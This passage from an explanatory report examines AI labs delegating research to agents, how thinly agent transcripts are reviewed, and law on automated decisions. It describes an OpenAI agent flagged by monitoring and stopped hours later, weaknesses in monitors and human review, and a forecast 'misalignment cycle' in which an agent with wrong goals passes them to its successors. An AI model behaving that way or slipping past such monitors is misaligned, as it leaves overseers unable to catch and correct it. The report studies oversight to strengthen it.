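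An outside estimate is lower still. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other laboratories' models included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. These measures cover different periods, but it makes sense that progress has sped up less than code output, since plenty of code never makes a model better. Globaia, which also summarises the study, adds that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. Agents can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model.

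### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic measures delegation on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation:

- **AL0:** AI plays no part.
- **AL1 and AL2:** AI assists, to increasing degrees.
- **AL3, "AI collaborates":** agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together.
- **AL4, "AI leads":** agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve.
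- **AL5:** AI works with full autonomy.

At AL4, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow and fix it, and the agent investigates, writes a change, tests it and submits it for approval. At AL3, the researcher would decide at each stage what to look at next.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

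IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

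One Claude model rated how independently another worked, and the two may share errors. For example, both could take a confidently written work log as proof that an agent needed little help, when an engineer had spent the afternoon correcting the agent in conversation. Anthropic could check for such errors by asking the staff who did a few hundred of the tasks to rate them as well.

The jump from under 1% to 26% also makes the change look more sudden than it may have been. With most work at AL3, a modest improvement in the agents, or in how much staff trust them, can move many tasks to AL4 at once. The upward trend is clear enough, but extrapolating from it is not a reliable way to predict when the share will reach 100%.

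In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies increasingly hand off "important high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment decisions". The figure doesn't support this, because people still approve the outputs at AL4. The body of the report also describes decision-making as the least advanced part of handoff.

### One transcript in a million

People review a much smaller share of what agents do. The 100,000 or so transcripts (records of agents' sessions) that Anthropic's software flags each week, of which people read about 50, are only one or two in every thousand. That makes it possible to work out the total:

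- At two flags per thousand, 100,000 flags imply 50 million transcripts a week, and people read one in a million.
- At one flag per thousand, they imply 100 million transcripts, and people read one in two million.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's reports that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review. That share is larger than the other company's, but the two companies count different things, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful.

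The Anthropic calculation covers only the company's most-used internal platform and leaves out most of the checking. Other software examines an agent's actions before they take effect. In August 2026, according to IT之家, this software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 21,000 actions. AI also filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people read the 50 it ranks as most urgent.

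Claude also reviews every proposed code change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's claude.ai service. The existing process had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition. But the test doesn't show that Claude reviews code better than the engineers, because it left out every bug they had caught in time.

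Staff also supervise the agents they work with day to day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many now build tools to keep track of agents instead. So staff see far more than 50 transcripts a week, but they can't be reading everything the agents produce.

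Reading the 50 most worrying transcripts is a sensible use of time, but it reveals little about problems the software failed to flag. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million unflagged transcripts contains a serious problem, a reader who never missed a problem would have to read about 3 million of them and find no serious problems. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

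At this scale, safety depends mainly on how good the monitoring software is, which a laboratory can test with planted errors. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has some stake in recommending more of them. But Apollo is right that the human part of monitoring needs testing too. Anthropic says it didn't extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

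### Two and a half hours to stop a run

In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, most of the time it took to stop an agent's run passed after a person had begun reviewing the agent's behaviour. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

Faster detection would therefore have made little difference. OpenAI expects staff either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes, and this response was slow by that standard. There may have been a good reason for the delay, since stopping a run can destroy valuable work and a reviewer may need to find someone with the authority to do it. A company can settle who has that authority beforehand by letting any reviewer pause a run but having someone more senior decide whether to restart it.

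Pistillo and colleagues want companies to split this delay into three parts when they report it, from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy. They also worry about a surge of flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them would take less than the 100 weeks needed at 50 a week, because Anthropic already leaves nearly all of its flags to software and its staff could read faster in an emergency. A surge of serious cases would still be dangerous, since the agents would keep working while people caught up.

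Slow review also gives companies a reason to let software stop agents without waiting for a person. Automatic stopping would probably have shortened the OpenAI incident, but it would also move one more decision from people to software.

### Who chooses what to research

Agents perform best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

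In another project from April 2026, Anthropic gave agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

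The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic called direction-setting "the only meaningful role a human played". That role included deciding what counted as success, so people kept control over the purpose of the work. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which showed that the scoring rules were less complete than they had looked.

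Weaker evidence suggests that agents are getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025 and 64% for the best model from April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test can show that models improved, but not that they generally choose better than researchers.

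People may not remain in charge of research just by choosing the problems if they delegate everything else. Anthropic disputes that choosing problems is the part that matters, arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. In the farming trial, choices of method largely settled the recommendations. A laboratory director may likewise choose the question and still learn only what the agents' experiments were set up to find.

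An agent's authority over research depends partly on how much computing it can use without asking. An agent that has to request computing for each experiment it proposes still needs a person's approval. One with a large computing budget of its own can pursue a line of research for weeks before anyone decides whether it was worthwhile.

### Who approves a training run or a release

People still make the decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run, deploying a model internally or releasing it to the public. These decisions rest with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and, at Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer.

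That is current practice, but it is much less clear which of these decisions the companies have formally reserved for people. In its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but it hasn't said which ones. Its policy on when a model is safe enough to develop and release had reached version 3.4 by July, so the company can revise an approval rule in such a policy.

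Changes to the monitoring of agents should be near the top of any list of decisions reserved for people, because a mistaken cut in monitoring makes every later mistake harder to find. Yet Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choices such as committing a large amount of computing to a project but leaves out decisions about relaxing oversight.

People can also lose much of their real authority over decisions reserved for them. Agents now create many of the tests for new models, and they filter, summarise and analyse the results. Anthropic has warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on a model for work that affects the integrity of its tests. An executive who approves a release after reading an agent's summary of tests that agents designed has formal authority over the release, but how much real authority they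 have depends on whether someone at the company looked at the tests independently.

### Why the laboratories keep delegating

The companies' main reason for reducing human involvement is speed. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session, that is eight hours of waiting and two of work. Making the agent twice as fast shortens the session to nine hours, but halving the waits shortens it to six, and removing them shortens it to two. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. As agents get faster, companies gain more by removing people from the process.

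This overstates what the company would gain overall, because an idle agent costs little and one person can run several sessions at once. But the companies do face pressure, especially since they expect that whoever gets ahead first may stay ahead.

Delegation also gets useful work done when nobody would otherwise have had time for it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

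Apollo warns that developers can't yet guarantee that agents pursue the intended goals. An agent with the wrong goals that helps train and test its successor could pass those goals on to a more capable model, which could then do the same. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". The cycle is a forecast, and it could occur even if people still had some role in the process.

The companies accept much of this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors. The disagreement with Apollo is therefore mostly about whether oversight can keep up while delegation continues.

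Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. For example, a team that produces 60 code changes a day, each needing ten minutes of review, has no gap if it has ten hours a day for reviewing them. If agents raise output eightfold, the team needs 80 hours and is 70 short. Software that reliably clears seven out of eight changes would close the gap, but if it clears changes that needed a person's attention, the gap remains and nobody can see it.

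Automation can also narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously, which employees would not tolerate. But it can widen the gap too, because researchers who no longer work with the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, and a laboratory with far fewer researchers has fewer people who could object.

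In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and the threshold is of little use as a warning if people can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

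Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028. Their definition of complete handoff requires agents to have both the ability and the authority to make every decision. But a company may well expect to have an automated researcher by then without intending to let it approve its own release.

### What laboratories could report

Most of what outsiders know about delegation comes from figures that the companies chose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. IT之家 reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety research, a figure Anthropic calls a conservative estimate.

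Averages like these can hide a lot. Imagine a company with ten research projects of equal size. If agents lead 26% of the tasks in each, it reports 26%. If they lead every task in two projects and 7.5% of the tasks in the other eight, it also reports 26%, although in those two projects people no longer do any of the steps closely. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each kind of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. They also propose that companies disclose:

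- how much computing agents can spend on experiments without approval;
- which decisions the company reserves for people;
- how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for those decisions;
- any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

The flawed-proposal test is the most informative of these because it measures whether approvers catch flaws. It would be hard to use on a chief executive who approves a few releases a year, because there would be too few cases to calculate a rate. A company could instead run practice decisions with the same people and the same kind of paperwork.

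Chan and colleagues suggest simpler starting points, such as recording how researchers spend their time, what permissions agents have and when staff use AI in high-stakes decisions. They propose that governments collect some of this information confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to draw up a common format. A California state agency recommended in November 2026 that the law require companies to report automation levels.

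OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capability, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and commit not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data but notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. It also doesn't measure delegation, so a laboratory could stay within such a limit and still give the same model authority over one more decision every month.

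Voluntary disclosure has already proved difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check the reasoning behind them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing went to safety was also dropped partway through the study. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff.

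Companies can fairly keep research results confidential because of competition, which may also justify giving some figures only to a regulator. But competition is a poor reason to withhold a list of the decisions that a company's agents may never make, because the list would give rivals almost nothing they could use to build a better model.

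## Law, responsibility and the right to contest a decision

AI laboratories can mostly choose which decisions to reserve for people. Banks, employers and universities often can't, because European law restricts decisions about individuals in which no person takes part. It is less settled how much a person has to do, and who should be responsible for the result when the person and the agent are both wrong.

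### When a score counts as a decision

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

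An institution can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

The word "solely" seems to leave companies a loophole, since a company could let software do all the work, have somebody else sign, and say that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

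SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

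In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

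Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was doubtful whether a score could be a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Another scoring company could therefore argue that its clients behave differently. The ruling sets no percentage threshold for when a client draws "strongly" on a score.

How often a committee agrees with an agent would be a poor test of whether the committee reads the applications. If the agent's rankings are excellent, a committee will nearly always agree with them whether it reads every application or none. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what the committee does when the agent is wrong. An institution can find this out by planting errors.

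In the university research office, the clearest problem is the 60 applications that the agent screens out before the committee meets. No person takes part in those refusals, so Article 22 covers them if losing a grant affects a researcher seriously enough. The ranking of the other 180 is a harder case. The SCHUFA judges were worried about a gap in legal protection when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, but here one university is responsible for both the ranking and the awards. A court would probably ask whether the committee assessed the applications itself or just approved the ranking.

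### Human involvement that is more than symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people had been meaningfully involved in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts. Uber had deactivated the accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud, so the drivers could no longer work through the app. The company said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases and agreed on the outcome. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

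The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber hadn't made clear what qualified these employees to judge the cases, and they hadn't spoken to the drivers. European data protection authorities similarly say in their guidance that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

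The ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because only the company has the records. Its logs would be good evidence of real involvement if they showed that reviewers spent 20 minutes on each file, looked at trip records the software hadn't used and cleared 150 of 1,000 flagged drivers. A log of 1,000 approvals at 30 seconds each would not be good evidence, even with two signatures on every approval.

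Drivers need records too, and Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to their own data to defend their rights at work, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). The article reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that changes proposed by the European Commission would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU.

Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft from the member states dropped this idea. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package, which they settled in October, but members of the European Parliament have proposed more than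 1,000 amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The existing article applies until the legislation is finished.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee those systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. In education, the list in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a student's level of study and detecting cheating in tests. In employment, it covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and allocating tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits. An agent like Luna, which recommended dismissing a shop worker in San Francisco, would be high-risk in the EU.

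Providers, the companies that develop these systems, have to design them for oversight. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's published text, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

*Article 26*, from the same European Commission series, also places duties on deployers, the institutions that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

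Neither article requires a person to approve each decision or to catch any particular share of errors. The list doesn't mention time, though one could argue that "support" includes it. A committee of competent, trained and fully authorised professors might therefore comply even if they had only one minute per application.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the university decides that the committee will meet for four hours. The awareness duty is also hard to enforce, since an inspector can't easily prove that a reviewer was unaware. Recchia's experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness may not help much anyway.

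These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the education and employment uses because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits software that stays the same for years, but if a college's admissions agent gets a new underlying model every few months, someone will have to decide which updates count as significant design changes.

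The Act also exempts some systems that fall within the listed areas, such as those that only prepare for a decision or perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of how this works:

| Use of AI | Treatment |
|---|---|
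| Evaluating applications for admission | High-risk |
| Assessing who is eligible for a scholarship | High-risk |
| Proposing grades for work that counts towards a final mark | High-risk |
| Sorting applications into categories and flagging duplicates | Exempt |
| Averaging marks that teachers have already given | Exempt |
| Confirming or rejecting an invigilator's suspicion of cheating | Exempt |
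| Answering general questions about admission | Not on the list |

Most of this is reasonable, but the cheating example is doubtful. The European Commission treats the AI as improving a human activity that is already complete. But the invigilator has only a suspicion at that point and decides whether to report the student after reading the AI's analysis, which invites confirmation bias.

Sorting can also amount to deciding, for instance if nobody opens the applications that the software has labelled "incomplete". The SCHUFA judges refused for a similar reason to treat a score as mere preparation for a decision. The sorting exemption applies only if the system takes no decision on admission, so an admissions office has to check what its staff do with each category as well as what the supplier says the software is for.

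The list also has gaps. It includes scholarships for students but not research grants for professors, so the Act may not cover an agent in the research office, even though it covers a very similar one in the scholarships office.

### Two American rules on hiring

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools, since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor test a tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. But the rules apply to a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule conclusions that people reached in other ways.

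An employer can therefore decide that the New York law doesn't apply to it because its recruiters consider all the factors together. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The study couldn't determine how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't cover them. A token human reviewer might be enough to keep an employer outside the law, although one didn't help Uber in Amsterdam.

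Illinois avoids this problem. Since January 2026, its employers may not use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline or dismissal in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and they must tell workers when they use it for these purposes. The ban applies however much a person contributed to the decision, so an employer can't avoid it by having someone sign off. But neither law entitles a rejected applicant to have a person reconsider the case.

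### Who answers for an AI's mistake

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel, a rule stated on another page of the same website. Air Canada refused a refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

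In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But it would be odd to hold an airline responsible for a chatbot that describes its refund policy and not for an agent that grants or refuses refunds.

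Company law also keeps people answerable for how companies are run. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person, and in Britain at least one must be. An AI system like SKAI, which has a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, couldn't be a director of a Delaware company. One reason for such rules is that directors owe the company care and loyalty, and a court can make them pay damages if they fail in those duties, a threat that wouldn't deter software.

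Directors can rely on an AI agent's work, but Delaware law protects them mainly when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether a forecast that comes directly from an agent would qualify. If the finance director checks the forecast and presents it to the board, the other directors are more likely to be protected, and it is clear who was responsible for finding any errors.

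Some philosophers think that certain mistakes leave nobody to hold responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns will do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would be unjust to blame either of them for harm caused in this way, so society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for that harm.

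One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly what will go wrong. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite. Air Canada couldn't have predicted the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, but it could have known that chatbots give wrong answers. This reply is convincing when an institution has been careless, but weaker when the institution tested and monitored an agent properly and something still went wrong. There may then be no one to blame, though the law can still make the institution pay, as it sometimes does for accidents that were nobody's fault.

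Compensation doesn't settle every question of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish deserving blame for a decision from being able to account for it, and argue that AI can create gaps in each. Moffatt received compensation, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. That hardly matters for a refund, but when a public body refuses someone a permit, an explanation may matter more to them than money.

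### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite danger is that an institution blames someone too easily. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the technology much as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. Her cases include the Air France crash of 2009. The plane's speed sensors iced up, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Much of the later discussion centred on their errors.

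An approval form can create the same situation in an office. A finance officer who must approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a fraud gets through, the log will record the officer's name but not who set the target. The EDU Ledger's *Who, Me?* (2026) warns of a different outcome, in which institutions spread blame so thinly across a complicated workflow that it no longer matters.

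The person closest to a mistake sometimes deserves the blame. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations when others questioned them. The lawyers had the skill, the time and a professional duty to check the cases. Excusing them because the software made the original mistake would have given other lawyers less reason to check their citations.

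The lawyers and the finance officer differ in how much control they had. Before an institution names someone as responsible for an agent, it should ask how long that person has for each case, what they can see besides the agent's summary, and what happens to them if they stop the process. If an officer has 72 seconds per case, the manager who set that target should be responsible for what the officer misses.

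### Whether oversight rules do harm

Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, as many of the experiments on reviewers suggest. He also argues that because the policies assume people can, they make it look acceptable to use algorithms that are too unreliable or controversial to use at all. For example, an agency that would never let a faulty system decide who gets a benefit may adopt it if a caseworker has to sign off on its decisions.

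Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2024) agrees that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, but points out that democracies have long had the same problem with officials. They handle it by limiting terms of office, having groups take important decisions, demanding reasons and letting courts review the results, rather than by finding perfect officials. Laux proposes building oversight of AI on similar principles, so that it doesn't depend on any one reviewer being careful.

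He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects one. The grants committee is part of making the decision, since there is no award until it approves the list. This kind of oversight can fail because people sign without reading, so it may help to have two members judge some applications separately. An officer who can recall a letter is correcting a decision. Such oversight can fail because nobody notices a mistake, so it needs good alarms and a way for applicants to complain.

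The two proposals are compatible, and each covers a weakness in the other. Laux's principles are plausible, but officials and algorithms fail in different ways, and a panel of three people who all defer to the same agent may be no better than one. The evidence Green demands would expose that. But few offices could prove that their staff made good decisions before any algorithm was introduced. Green's demand is fair if an agency has to show only that the agent and its overseers do better than the old process did, but an agency that has to show that oversight catches nearly every error will keep the old process and its mistakes.

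### What an appeal needs

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, but that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and help reshape it. Reviewers work for the institution, but an appeal gives the affected person a part in the process. An appeal works only if that person receives notice and reasons, and if the reviewer can change the result.

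People can't contest a decision that they don't know about. If software filters out a job applicant, they may never hear back. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, institutions will have to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them, but a line in the application form might be enough. A useful notice arrives with the decision and explains how to appeal and by when.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European federation of consumer groups, says that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. An applicant who is told "We counted two publications because we could not match the third to your name" can send proof that the third is theirs. "You scored 61 and needed 65" doesn't show them what to challenge.

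In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a person must get an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. It may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, including when a person made the decision using an AI's output. The EU didn't postpone this right, but it did postpone the rules that define the high-risk systems the right applies to, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

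An agent can easily write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the result. Besides a written justification, institutions should therefore give applicants the facts and the rule that the agent applied, so that applicants can check them.

An appeal needs a reviewer who can change the result. The reviewer needs the original application as well as the agent's summary, and shouldn't be the person who approved the refusal or another copy of the same model. If the research office has already spent the money for all 20 grants, an applicant who wins an appeal can't receive one, so the office could hold back one grant until the deadline for appeals has passed.

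Courts are too slow to replace this. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU did not rule until December 2023. Even then, it only answered a question of law for the German court hearing her case.

Few people appeal even when they have a good chance of winning. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, studied refusals to approve treatment in 2023 by private Medicare plans, which insure older people. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of the ones they reconsidered. So appeals changed about one refusal in ten. People probably appeal the worst refusals, so the others were probably wrong less often. But if even a fifth of the others were wrong, insurers left nearly twice as many wrong refusals in place as they corrected on appeal. Insurers use both staff and software,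 so these figures don't measure AI decisions in particular.

When an appeal reveals an agent's error, the institution can also correct that error for people who never appealed. If one applicant proves that the agent failed to match a publication to a name, the office can search all 240 applications for the same error and reopen every case it affected.

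## Does more autonomy for agents detach an institution from its decisions?

A university that hears appeals and corrects its AI agent's errors answers for its decisions, but that doesn't settle whether it made them. According to one argument, an institution decides less for itself whenever it gives an agent more autonomy:

1. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer human judgments go into each decision.
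2. An institution decides only through the judgments of its people.
3. So the more autonomy its agents have, the less the institution decides.

If this is right, every institution that keeps extending its agents' autonomy is on its way to institutional detachment.

### Do people judge less when agents do more?

An agent with more autonomy asks people fewer questions and so gets fewer answers. This reduces human judgment only if people were using their judgment when they answered.

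Anthropic studied this in early 2026 among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve every action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Blockchain News reports how new users compared with people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
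| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users more often stopped approving actions in advance, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so many had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Interrupting an agent probably takes more judgment than approving its next step, because the user first has to notice a reason to interrupt.

The comparison has weaknesses. New users had less need to interrupt because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been keener on autonomy from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

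Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has stronger evidence that many approvals involve little judgment. Users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

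Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. Still, if a session consists of one plan and 100 actions, a user who reviews only the plan gives up 100 of 101 approvals but probably a much smaller share of the judgment.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, including its team plan. Anthropic therefore changed how authority was divided between people and agents in any team that had never chosen a setting. The change may well have made the team's work safer, but nobody on the team had decided on it.

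### Staff, lotteries and agents

The claim that an institution decides only through its people's judgments fits ordinary delegation well. When a university president lets an admissions officer choose the students, the judgments still come from one of the university's people. Delegating to an AI agent seems different because the judgments no longer come from anyone at the university.

But institutions also make decisions in which nobody judges the individual case. A school with 100 places and 150 qualified applicants may draw lots. Nobody judges that a particular child should miss out, yet the school has decided how to fill its places, and disappointed parents would complain to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that an individual who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin likewise has to answer for the outcome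 and can't blame the coin.

A count of an institution's judgments has to include earlier ones about which rule or method to use. One such judgment can settle thousands of cases, so a drop in judgments per case doesn't show that the institution decides less.

An AI agent falls between a lottery and an employee. Unlike a lottery, it has to interpret its instructions, as an employee would. But Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that reputation and penalties restrain agents less than they restrain employees, because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent.

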